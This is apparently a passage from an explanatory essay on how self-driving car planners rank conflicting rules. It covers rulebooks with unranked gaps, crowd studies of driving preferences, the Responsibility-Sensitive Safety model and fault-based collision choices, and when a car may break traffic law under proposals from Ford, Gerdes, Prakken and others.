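A planner can look for a single best score when the ranking of rules is complete, but if the ranking has gaps, several trajectories may be unbeaten, like b and c. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) points out that the number of unbeaten paths can grow exponentially with the size of the map.

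The test used a road map with 321,270 points and 794,830 connections, and one top rule above three lower rules with no ranking among them. An existing method for finding every unbeaten path failed to finish any of the trips within five minutes on a laptop. The new algorithm finished all but the three largest. It took less than five seconds when it explored no more than 100,000 partial routes, and about a minute for up to a million.

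The algorithm runs even faster when it is allowed to approximate. It groups paths that reach the same point with similar scores and continues with only one path from each group. This made it up to roughly 100 times faster than the exact search. With a tolerance of 1 percent on randomly generated maps, it was up to 16 times faster than an approximate version of the older method.

The approximation may discard a path that is far better on the lower rule and only slightly worse on the top one. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues give an example with a tolerance of 10 percent, in which one path scores 1 on the top rule and 1,000,000 on the lower rule, while another scores 1.001 and 1. The algorithm treats the two as equivalent, so it may keep the first and discard the second. They considered a definition that would favour the second path, but it lacks a mathematical property that their proof of correctness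 needs.

For a car, this matters most when every trajectory breaks the top rule. Suppose two trajectories hit B at the same speed, but one also mounts the pavement. Under an exact comparison, the one that stays on the road is better. The approximate definition allows any loss on a lower rule when two trajectories tie on a broken top rule, so the algorithm may return only the one that mounts the pavement. A final exact comparison would not help if the algorithm had already discarded the better trajectory.

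These searches were for routes across a map, so the times do not transfer directly to a planner that looks a few seconds ahead. But a planner that replans ten times a second has little time to find every unbeaten trajectory, and it would still have to pick one. nuTonomy's developers avoided the problem by filling every gap in the order of the rules before the car drove. Censi and colleagues describe a process in which regulations ideally set the important priorities, developers add their own until the order is complete, and the planner then searches for the best trajectory.

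### Who should fill the gaps?

Censi and colleagues report that the rulebooks in nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for cars that drove themselves in a limited area. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, far too many to debate one by one. They would instead sort the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which form only about 66 pairs.

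They consider human safety the clear top priority and treat the order of the other groups of rules as open to discussion. They think the most important priorities, especially those about safety and liability, should be set by national and global regulations after an informed public debate, not by engineers. Manufacturers could then decide the rest. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* suggests that the same public rulebook could also be used to judge a car's driving afterwards.

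This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on regulators making the important decisions. If they leave two rules unranked, the developer will rank them, because the car needs a complete order or some other way to choose, even if that is just taking the first trajectory the software finds. A gap in the public rulebook therefore moves the decision to a company, where fewer people can see it.

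Whether a lack of agreement is a problem depends on why it exists. Sometimes people have no preference, and leaving the decision to a developer does no harm. *DriveJudge* (2026), a method for evaluating self-driving cars with AI models, removes pairs of trajectories from an earlier collection of human judgements when neither is clearly preferable. In one such pair, the car either creeps forward or stays still, and both are safe. Forcing people to pick one adds noise, because the answer doesn't reflect a real difference in quality.

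In other cases, such as the two-pedestrian case, people care a great deal but disagree. With a single rule against hitting people, scored by squared impact speed, there is no gap in the ranking and the car swerves into B. But a regulator who took B's complaint seriously could split this into one rule against hitting someone already in the car's path and another against hitting someone who was safe. Braking in lane then scores 78 on the first rule and 0 on the second, while swerving scores 0 and 46. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule differently, according to who would be at fault.

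If nobody ranks those two rules, the options are incomparable, and no lower rule can settle the matter. A developer would have to choose among three ways of filling the gap:

- If protecting people who were safe comes first, the car stays in its lane, even if swerving would only brush B at walking pace.
- If protecting people already in the car's path comes first, the car swerves, even if it would hit B much harder than A.
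- If the developer merges the rules, the car stays in its lane only if harm to B counts more than about 1.7 times as much as harm to A.

The third option seems best, since the other two ignore how badly each person would be hurt. But it requires a number that the public rulebook would not contain. Leaving the two rules unranked would accurately show that the public had not agreed on an order, but calling the resulting car neutral would be misleading. A regulator could at least require companies to publish every priority and weight they added.

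Smaller choices deserve some scrutiny too. *ScenicRules* describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting passenger comfort ahead of staying in its lane. That may be reasonable on an empty road, but other road users might want to know that the car will do this.

### Do people agree on one order?

If most people ranked the rules in the same way, regulators could adopt that order. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected data that can help test whether people agree. They built 92 traffic scenes in a simulator, with several ways for the car to drive through each. They showed people pairs of videos of the same scene and asked in which one the car drove more reasonably. All 65 participants reported more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. They made 40,560 judgements about 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

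More than nine in ten participants chose the same video on 763 of the pairs, but there was no clear favourite on another 180, where the vote was 60 to 40 or closer.

Experts had written a 14-rule rulebook without seeing the data. It could not compare the videos in 118 pairs. On the other pairs, it matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9 percent of the time. Even the median participant matched the crowd only 84.1 percent of the time. The researchers also trained several machine-learning models on the judgements. The best, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 82.3 percent.

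The rulebook's strict priorities helped in one important case, where the car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of the 34 participants, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook gave the same answer because it ranked pedestrians first, but the random forest's answer was to hit the pedestrian. A model that matches people's preferences more often overall can still make a much worse mistake.

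In another scene, the car could either pass much too close to a vehicle on its right or stray slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping enough distance from other vehicles, so its strict order favoured the close pass, but all 14 participants preferred that the car stray slightly. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule when it falls below some threshold, and they would learn that threshold from data.

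The study also shows that people can still have a preference where a rulebook has a gap. Most of the 118 incomparable pairs arose because the experts had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. In one of these pairs, 11 of 14 participants preferred the same video. They may have noticed something the rules left out, such as how close the car came on each side relative to its speed.

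The scenes were simple, with sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something. The participants were all experienced drivers, who might judge a close pass differently from a pedestrian. The results are therefore more useful for everyday conflicts than for deciding whom a car should hit.

*ScenicRules*, published in February 2026, uses the same judgements to ask whether the order should change with the situation. Its 19 rules would allow more than 10³⁵ possible rankings, so the researchers sort them into seven groups and rank the groups. They give three examples of when the order might change:

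- An ambulance on duty may put progress above keeping to the correct side of the road.
- In dense traffic, rules that make the car predictable may deserve a higher rank, because hesitation confuses other drivers.
- A car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance.

With one fixed order, the benchmark matched the crowd on 80.9 percent of pairs. An algorithm then adjusted the order for each scene. It started with the default order, tried swapping each pair of rule groups, kept the swap that best matched the human judgements, and repeated this until no swap improved the match. Safety-critical rules always stayed on top. Agreement rose to 85.08 percent when the algorithm could swap only neighbouring groups and to 85.97 percent when it could swap any two.

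This is weaker evidence that priorities depend on context than it seems, because the algorithm chose each scene's order using the same judgements that were then used to measure its success. The data did not cover progress or comfort, so only four groups could move, but that still allowed 24 orders per scene. Picking the best of 24 will usually improve the match somewhat, even if people's priorities never change. A better test would tune the order on some scenes and check it on new scenes of the same kind.

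Part of the disagreement may also come from how the rules measure violations. When the researchers judged whether a car was on the correct side of the road by its centre instead of its whole body, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs, and agreement fell by about 2 percentage points. Two countries could rank the rules the same way and still get different driving if they scored one rule differently.

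One scene gives a more specific reason to doubt a fixed order. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default order favours changing lanes to give them more room, but most participants wanted the car to hold its course, so the algorithm moved predictability above the rules about keeping a distance. The researchers suggest another explanation: participants did not hold the car responsible for a gap that the pedestrians themselves had closed. If so, the order of the rules may have been fine, but the rulebook lacked a way to account for who caused the violation.

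## Can fault decide which collision to accept?

Rulebook designers can account for who caused a violation by building fault into the rules. The best-known attempt to define fault for self-driving cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They wanted a car that never causes a crash, although other road users may still crash into it.

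Like Goodall, they accepted that no car can avoid every crash, since the only way to stay out of reach of other drivers is not to drive. The law asks human drivers only to take reasonable care. RSS turns this duty of care into formulas, based on five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
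5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

### How much room is enough?

The first rule requires a safe gap. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. The gap must be large enough for the rear car to stop anyway:

*d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B*

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's. The response time ρ is the longest the rear car may take to start braking, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, and b is the least it must brake afterwards. B is the hardest braking by the front car that the rear car must allow for. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

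Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. If both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the required gap is 18.4 metres:

| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance covered at the starting speed before braking | 4.2 |
| ½aρ² | Extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.1 |
| (v + aρ)²/2b | Rear car's braking distance | 26.2 |
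| u²/2B | Front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | 12.1 |

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than B. A higher B is safer but spreads traffic out. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every moving car as if it were standing still, and the gap would grow to 30.5 metres. The engineering association IEEE (2022) cites a German regulation that lets developers assume braking of at most 10 m/s², which would make the gap about 21 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what drivers may assume about each other.

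When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, then must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A similar formula covers sideways gaps. Two cars are in danger only when both gaps are too small, and the gap that became unsafe last determines the response. A car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and a car that comes up too fast from behind must brake. If they collide, whichever car failed to respond properly is responsible.

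The researchers designed these duties not to conflict. The car works out its response to each other road user separately and then obeys the strictest limit. RSS includes no duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because that could clash with the duty to brake for the car in front. The researchers also prove that nobody would collide if everybody responded properly. This makes RSS consistent in Marcus's sense, since there is a possible world in which everyone can obey all of its rules. But the proof covers only cars that start from a safe position, so it doesn't cover the two-pedestrian case, where A steps out when the car is already too close to stop.

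### When may the car swerve?

The fifth rule applies when another road user fails to respond properly. The car must then take evasive action if it can find a manoeuvre that meets these conditions:

- It avoids the collision, assuming that the other road user carries on as before, and takes the car out of danger.
- It begins within the limits that the car must respect towards everyone else.
- It stays within set limits on braking, acceleration and steering.

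Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* allows the car to cross lane lines to avoid a crash, but not to cause a different crash instead, even a milder one.

RSS therefore offers little guidance once a crash is certain. In the two-pedestrian case, it rules out the swerve because the car would hit B, and requires only that the car brake at b or harder. If b were 4 m/s², a car braking only that hard would hit A at about 42 km/h instead of 32. If A had stepped out without priority, the car would still not be responsible under RSS. Regulators could set b higher for self-driving cars, and any sensible developer would make the car brake as hard as the tyres allow. But the duty concerns who causes the crash and does not require the car to make it as mild as possible.

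### The nuTonomy experiment

Censi and colleagues ranked collisions by fault and tested the ranking on nuTonomy's planner. They presented the software with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. Both were moving towards the car at 1 m/s, so the one in the car's lane was going the wrong way. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 m/s² so that it could not avoid a collision. They scored each trajectory by the car's own forward speed at impact.

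When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave the car more distance to brake and so lowered the impact speed. The researchers then split the collision rule in two and made it more important to avoid collisions that would be the car's fault than collisions that someone else had caused. The planner then kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle that was going the wrong way.

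The second choice is the more violent crash, though probably not by much. With these figures, a car that braked in its lane would hit at about 15 km/h, and an extra metre of braking distance would reduce that to about 12 km/h.

The gap could be much larger, because a strict priority order puts no limit on it. Suppose a car can either stay in its lane and hit a wrong-way driver at 20 m/s, or swerve and scrape a van at 3 m/s. The scrape would be the car's fault, so a car following the ranking would accept the head-on crash, which could kill people in both vehicles. If harm is measured by squared speed, the crashes score 400 and 9. Swerving would still score lower even if harm caused by the car counted forty times as much as other harm.

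### Was A at fault?

A stepped into the road and B did not, but whether that puts A at fault depends on the street. If it does, a ranking by fault seems to favour staying in the lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give pedestrians priority on a typical residential street, where cars must yield and be cautious. On some other roads, cars have priority and may assume that people will stay on the pavement. The table applies nuTonomy's ranking to both kinds of street, scoring each collision by squared impact speed.

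| Who has priority | Trajectory | Score for collisions the car causes | Score for collisions others cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car | Brake in lane, hit A | 0 | 78 |
| The car | Swerve, hit B | 46 | 0 |
| Pedestrians | Brake in lane, hit A | 78 | 0 |
| Pedestrians | Swerve, hit B | 46 | 0 |

If the car has priority, it stays in its lane and hits A. If pedestrians have priority, the car is at fault either way, because it was going too fast to yield. The ranking then compares impact speeds, and the car swerves into B.

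Oddly, B loses the protection of the ranking because the car was driving badly, even though B has done nothing wrong on either street. Censi and colleagues write that their ranking fully captures RSS, but RSS would still forbid the swerve on the residential street, because it would cause a crash with B.

### Arguments for ranking by fault

One argument for using fault is predictability. Hasuo compares the principles of RSS to a contract in which each road user follows the rules and may assume that others will too. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as forbidding aggressive driving while permitting assertive driving, and notes that each society draws that line for itself. A pedestrian who knows where the line is can stay safe by respecting it. Choosing by fault also creates better incentives than choosing by predicted injury. In Goodall's example, a car that aimed for the motorcyclist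 with a helmet would penalise the rider for being careful, whereas a car that chose by fault would put the risk on people who broke the rules.

Another argument is fairness to bystanders. Whether someone was already in danger is partly luck, but fault depends less on luck, because A chose to step out. The car isn't punishing A, which answers the critics' objection that a broken leg is an absurd penalty for a moment's inattention. Someone will be hurt either way, and B can reasonably ask why it should be the person who did nothing to cause that. This is a good reason to give harm to B some extra weight, but it does not justify killing A to spare B a bruise.

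Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put more emphasis on a third argument, that engineers can verify that a car meets a duty not to cause crashes. They assume the public will want a fatality rate a thousand times lower than human drivers', or one death per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Waymo's 200 million miles are well above the 30 million that the same calculation requires for matching human drivers, but far short of 30 billion. RSS instead requires checking current positions and speeds and proving that the proper response works from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives such a proof for following distances, using KeYmaera X, software that checks mathematical proofs.

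The proof holds only if its assumptions about the road are correct. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that changing and uncertain conditions make it hard to guarantee safety without making the car too cautious to be useful. For example, if ice reduced the rear car's braking from 4 to 2 m/s² while the front car was still on dry road, the safe gap at 50 km/h would grow from 18.4 to about 45 metres. A car that always allowed for hidden ice would hold up traffic behind it.

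Verification is also a better reason to use RSS to prevent crashes than to use fault to choose between them. Once a crash is certain, the car can estimate the impact speeds from the distances and its braking. To assign fault, it also has to know who had the right of way, which may depend on a traffic light it cannot see.

### Children and confused people

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car approaching a crossing on a green light while a pedestrian waits at a red one. The car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and is hit, the car is not responsible for the collision.

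That may be fair to an adult who ignores the light, but the pedestrian could be a five-year-old, or someone with dementia who does not understand the signal. Such people aren't to blame for breaking the rules, and the risk of being hit won't deter them.

Defenders of RSS can reply that it requires caution before an emergency arises. Mobileye gives the example of a school drop-off zone, where drivers know that children act unpredictably. On its safety methodology page, Mobileye also describes a child on a fast electric bike who might dart out from between parked cars. A car slow enough to stop for every such child would block traffic, and no human drives that slowly, so society has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

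This is a fair point about speed, since everyone benefits when traffic moves. But a society can accept some risk to children to have useful roads without agreeing that, when a crash is unavoidable, a child who ran into the road should get less protection than an adult who didn't.

To exempt people who are not to blame, the car would have to recognise them. Its sensors might identify a small child, but they could not reliably detect dementia. Engineers could instead apply the fault ranking only to collisions between vehicles, where the person at fault is usually a licensed driver. That would remove the worst cases, but the ranking could still put a passenger at risk because their driver was going the wrong way, even though the passenger had broken no rule.

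### Fault and the company's liability

Critics can also suspect that fault matters to companies mainly because it determines who pays. Censi and colleagues openly call their example a "liability-aware specification", and Hasuo presents RSS as a way to limit manufacturers' exposure to unexpected liabilities. If a company pays only for crashes that its cars cause, it has a financial reason to prefer a severe crash that is someone else's fault to a mild one that is its own fault.

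A defender could answer that liability is not arbitrary, since courts developed the duty of care over many cases and a car that avoids causing harm will often do what people think is right. Clear limits on liability may also bring safer cars to market sooner. These are good reasons for a company to want a definition of fault, but they do not show that a car should accept a worse injury to avoid being at fault. The RSS definition also needs independent scrutiny because a company that sells self-driving systems proposed it. Even if a car met every RSS duty, a court might still decide it was negligent.

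### When nobody or everybody is at fault

In some crashes, no one is clearly at fault under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another at a safe distance. The front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle that the second driver couldn't see, and the second car hits that vehicle. The second driver was entitled to assume that the front car was keeping its own safe distance. The front driver behaved badly but wasn't in the crash.

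In other crashes, more than one party is at fault. A pedestrian might step out against a red light in front of a speeding car. Under RSS, both can have failed in their duties, but a planner with one rule for collisions that are its own fault and another for collisions that are someone else's has to choose which rule to apply.

When fault does not separate the options, a planner can compare harm instead, as nuTonomy's planner would if both collisions were the car's fault. The designers therefore need a measure of harm anyway, and they could treat fault as an extra weight on it. In the two-pedestrian case, the car would stay in its lane if the weight on harm to B were above the earlier threshold of about 1.7. The weight could be smaller when fault is shared, and the designers could leave it out for children.

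### RSS today

RSS has influenced an industry standard, IEEE 2846, which doesn't require developers to use RSS. Jack Weast of Intel, which then owned Mobileye, chaired the working group. IEEE (2022) reported that he had stepped down and that Francesca Favaro of Waymo had become acting chair. The standard, published that April, sets the minimum assumptions developers must consider about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave, such as how fast a pedestrian might cross or how hard a car ahead might brake. One of its scenarios includes pedestrians who cross against the signal, so developers cannot ignore people just because they are breaking a rule.

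IEEE's overview also lists, for information only, features of the safety models that contributors submitted. They include defining proper responses and distinguishing whoever starts a dangerous situation from whoever responds to it, both central to RSS. Several of the scenarios assume that the car can still avoid a collision, so they give no guidance on which collision to accept. IEEE's *WG* page adds that the standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

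The group has since published a guide to applying the standard and, in May 2026, an amendment covering more scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) names eight voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora. Mobileye is not among them, but it could be one of the group's four non-voting companies, which IEEE (2026) does not name.

Mobileye still uses RSS to govern how its cars drive, with the goal that their driving decisions never cause a crash. However, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) no longer treats this as enough. It also calls for the whole system to fail no more often than human drivers do, and for companies to disclose where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. The limit on the overall failure rate is useful because it also covers perception errors, which RSS does not prevent. Disclosure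 would let outsiders challenge the assumptions behind a company's idea of fault.

These choices affect a growing number of vehicles. Mobileye (2026) reports that its system is in more than 60 percent of the vehicles with valid German permits for testing Level 4 driving, in which a car drives itself within set limits without relying on a human to take over. In March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system after a year-long review that, according to Mobileye (2026), covered the company's processes, policies and allocation of safety responsibilities. The review is useful evidence about how the company manages safety, but it doesn't settle how a car should choose between two collisions.

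*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some driving functions on remote computers. Delays matter for such cars because the safe gap grows with response time. At 50 km/h, an increase in response time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds would increase the gap from 18.4 to about 23 metres.

Others treat RSS as one of several ways to assign fault. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) creates dangerous situations for a simulated car and then checks who was responsible. The researchers keep the other vehicle's movements fixed and replace the tested car's response with a model driver's. Their main model brakes harder as the danger grows, which they consider closer to human driving than a simple switch between safe and unsafe. They also use RSS and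 a third model to check whether the verdict depends on the choice of model. If it does, a planner that ranks collisions by fault would choose differently depending on which model its developers had picked.

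## When may the car break a traffic rule?

Most rule conflicts on real roads are milder than the choice between A and B. Three of them are familiar to almost every driver:

- A delivery van has double-parked, and the only way round it crosses a double yellow line.
- The speed limit on a highway is 65 mph, but the traffic is moving at 80.
- The car is waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it, and can make room only by crossing the stop line.

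Many human drivers would break the rule in all three cases without much thought. It is harder to say whether a company may program a car to do the same, because the company decides in advance for its whole fleet.

### The blocked lane

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a version of the first case. Their car drives along a straight road with one lane in each direction and a shoulder on the right. It minimises this cost:

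*J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the lane centre) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)*

On an empty road, the car simply drives down the middle of its lane. When an obstacle blocks the lane, it can brake to a stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. Its choice depends on how engineers have treated the lane boundaries:

| Lane boundaries | What the car does |
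|---|---|
| Hard constraints, or very costly to cross | Stops behind the obstacle and stays there |
| Soft, with a low cost on the left | Passes on the left if no traffic is coming |
| Soft, with a high cost on the left and a lower one on the right | Passes along the shoulder if that is safe |

Stopping behind an obstacle may be safest for the car itself, but the car then has no way to continue. The stopped car also lengthens the obstruction for everyone behind it.

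When the car passes on the left, a hard constraint against hitting other vehicles still applies. That constraint covers only vehicles the car has detected, so Gerdes and Thornton would keep the penalty for crossing into the oncoming lane high wherever the car cannot see far enough. Suppose the car needs to travel 20 metres in the oncoming lane at 5 m/s. This takes 4 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres, so the self-driving car needs to see at least 76 metres of empty road. If it can see only 50 metres, the planner may cause a collision that it failed to predict because the oncoming car was out of sight.

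### Is traffic law a limit or a cost?

Traffic law could be a fourth rule, ranked below Gerdes and Thornton's three rules about collisions. The car would obey the law unless doing so would cause a collision. It could then cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting someone, but not to get past a van.

Gerdes and Thornton doubt that people treat traffic laws as strict constraints. Drivers roll through stop signs, exceed the speed limit by a few miles per hour and use the shoulder to pass a car waiting to turn left. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other cars to stop completely. Drivers seem to weigh the time saved against the chance and cost of a ticket. Gerdes and Thornton therefore suggest treating collisions as constraints and traffic laws as costs.

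Someone therefore has to decide how heavily the car's software should penalize breaking the law. If the penalty is 60 points for crossing the line and 1 point for each second of waiting, the car crosses when it expects to wait more than a minute. If an engineer changed the 60 to 10, every car in the fleet would cross when it expected to wait more than ten seconds, and the public might never know.

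Gerdes and Thornton admit that programming a robot to bend the law systematically is "somewhat unsettling", but note that Google had already programmed its cars to speed when doing so was safer. They add that people stuck behind a slow car will be just as annoyed if it is driving itself, so rigidly lawful cars might struggle to win public acceptance. This is a fair prediction, but other drivers' annoyance is a weak reason for a company to break the law.

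### Ford's policy of always following the law

Gerdes later worked with Ford on a stricter approach. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he says the project grew out of Ford's policy of always following the law. The team asked whether that policy applied to automated driving and when, if ever, a car could ethically break a traffic law.

The resulting paper was written with Ford engineers. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the traffic code is only one part of the law. Court decisions and jury instructions add a broader duty of care towards other road users:

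- A Texas court held that leaving a lane is not an offence if it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.
- California's jury instructions note that ordinary care can include swerving as well as braking, if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision.
- A Florida court took a parking rule literally, and found that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop.

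The Texas decision nearly settles Lin's example of the fallen branch, but only in Texas. Few traffic violations reach an appeals court, which leaves many rules without similar guidance.

From this material, D'Amato and colleagues derive four principles, which they number 0, 1, 2A and 2B:

- **0:** The car owes a duty of care to every road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
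- **1:** The car may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or reduce an imminent collision. There must be no lawful way to avoid the collision, obeying the rule must be likely to cause greater harm, and the car must not breach its duty to anyone else.
- **2A:** Otherwise, the car follows every explicit traffic rule.
- **2B:** Where a rule calls for judgement, the car should choose manoeuvres that help traffic move, provided the risk is reasonable.

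Engineers put these principles into a planner by defining two main distances around the car. The duty-of-care envelope is the minimum acceptable distance to another road user, given the speeds and the state of the road. The collision envelope is a distance close to zero, with some allowance for sensor errors. If another road user enters the duty-of-care envelope, the car must try to restore the distance lawfully. It may break a traffic rule only if it predicts that the road user will enter the collision envelope.

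For example, suppose a pedestrian steps into a road with a double yellow line, and braking alone won't prevent a collision. The car crosses the line if the oncoming lane is empty. If a vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can.

In the two-pedestrian case, the car would also brake in its lane and hit A at 32 km/h, regardless of who had priority. Under nuTonomy's ranking by fault, the car would instead hit B on a residential street. The principles require the car to brake as hard as possible once a crash is certain, but RSS does not.

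But they count any collision as harm, however mild, so the car could not brush against B at walking pace to save A's life. Even a near miss could be forbidden. Suppose the car could avoid both people by passing 40 centimetres from B, but the duty-of-care envelope was 50 centimetres. It would have to stay in its lane and hit A. D'Amato and colleagues warn against making the envelope too large for this reason, but any fixed distance will sometimes rule out a manoeuvre that would harm no one.

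They also claim, too confidently, that their approach needs no new laws or "endless philosophical debate". The court decisions show that drivers may sometimes leave their lane, but the ban on trading one person's safety for another's comes from D'Amato and colleagues' own strict reading of the duty of care. They cite Thomson's 1985 paper in support, but in that paper Thomson says the bystander may turn the trolley.

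### Do convenience and traffic flow count?

Under these principles, whether the car may pass the double-parked van depends on the wording of the traffic code. Some codes let drivers enter the oncoming lane to avoid an "obstruction". Under such a code, the car may count the van as an obstruction and pass when it is reasonably safe. If the code has no such exception, the car has to wait, because convenience can affect how it interprets a vague rule but cannot justify breaking a clear one.

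D'Amato and colleagues accept that this may slow traffic. They want developers who think a rule does nothing for safety to raise it with regulators. Their best argument is that following the law keeps driving under democratic control. When a city lowers a speed limit, many human drivers ignore the change, but cars that follow the law would all slow down. If each company decided for itself how heavily to penalize speeding in its software, the city would lose some of that control.

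Gerdes told Stanford HAI that a car has no legal basis for speeding on the highway just because human drivers do. This is stricter than his earlier proposal to treat traffic laws as costs. By contrast, MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a law-review post, argues that manufacturers should not prioritise strict compliance when it causes dangerous situations. It suggests writing down how cars should handle such cases, or at least giving manufacturers some leeway.

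A car doing 65 mph among cars doing 80 may well create some danger, but keeping up creates danger too. With braking of 8 m/s², the car needs about 53 metres to stop from 65 mph and 80 metres from 80 mph, not counting its reaction time. Principle 1 also requires an imminent collision, and driving more slowly than others does not by itself make a collision imminent. The car would be allowed to speed up if a faster car were about to hit it and there were no other escape.

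A small tolerance for speeding might be reasonable. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes one formal version of traffic law that allows 5 percent above the speed limit to match real enforcement. Where the limit is 65 mph, that would permit about 68 mph, but not 80.

The law can also require a car not to hold up traffic. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* describes a Google car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. California forbids driving slowly enough to block normal traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safety, results from a slope or complies with the law. A car driving at the 65 mph limit therefore doesn't break this rule, however fast other cars are going. Dutch law has a general ban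 on endangering or impeding traffic, so a car that waited indefinitely behind a van to obey another traffic rule might be violating that ban.

Prakken thinks cars should treat legal rules as guidance to weigh against other considerations. For example, he says it is illegal but socially acceptable to pass a stationary vehicle where lane changes are forbidden if nothing is coming. Most people would probably agree, but this approach still leaves companies to decide which laws are safe to ignore.

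Some people also worry that others will take advantage of cars that follow the law closely. The columnist Holman Jenkins, quoted in WardsAuto, predicted that aggressive taxi drivers would learn to exploit a Google car's algorithms, so that it could never turn left or pull out into traffic. But a car can often be assertive without breaking the law, for example by moving promptly into a large enough gap.

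The ambulance case shows a weakness in the Ford principles. A patient might die if the car blocks an ambulance, but blocking it does not cause an imminent collision, so Principle 1 does not let the car cross the stop line. Courts can be more flexible and have treated avoiding human harm as a possible defence for speeding. Creeping into an empty junction to let an ambulance through seems at least as easy to justify. Regulators could write an explicit exception, which the car could then follow under Principle 2A.

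### How to write an exception

Engineers can write traffic rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true always, eventually or until something else happens. Manas and colleagues describe a system that combines basic rules with layers of exceptions. One of its basic rules forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows a car to do so carefully to get past a stalled vehicle. In simplified form, with G meaning "at every moment":

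- Without the exception: *G (not crossing)*
- With the exception: *G (crossing → vehicle ahead has stalled and oncoming lane is clear)*

The second formula allows the car to cross only when both conditions are true. Software can use the formula to check a planned trajectory, or to record after a trip that a crossing was justified. But the car still has to recognise a stalled vehicle. If it mistook the last car in a queue at a red light for a stalled one, it might overtake the whole queue.

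Vague rules must also be expressed in numbers. German law requires a "sufficient" following distance, and a common rule of thumb is half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 25 metres at 50 km/h. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) turns Chinese highway rules into similar conditions. Its following-distance rule requires 100 metres above 100 km/h but only 50 metres at or below that speed, so speeding up by 1 km/h can double the required gap.

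Ma and colleagues put their checks in a separate module after the planner. If the module predicts a violation, it changes the planner's targets and limits to bring the car back into compliance. In simulations based on recorded highway traffic, this raised the overall compliance rate from 13.85 to 84.46 percent and eliminated what they call active violations. Other drivers presumably caused the remaining violations, for example by cutting in.

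Another method uses defeasible rules, which apply unless a stronger or more specific rule overrides them. Prakken gives a Dutch example:

1. Article 3: a driver on a public road must keep to the rightmost lane.
2. Article 13: a driver in a motorway traffic jam does not have to.
3. Article 82: a driver must follow the instructions of an authorised official, such as a police officer.

Article 13 overrides Article 3 because it is more specific. Another article gives officials' instructions priority over both. In a traffic jam, the car may therefore choose its lane, unless a police officer directs it to a particular one.

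Engineers can instead write the exceptions into the rule itself:

*Keep to the rightmost lane, unless you are in a motorway traffic jam or an official tells you not to.*

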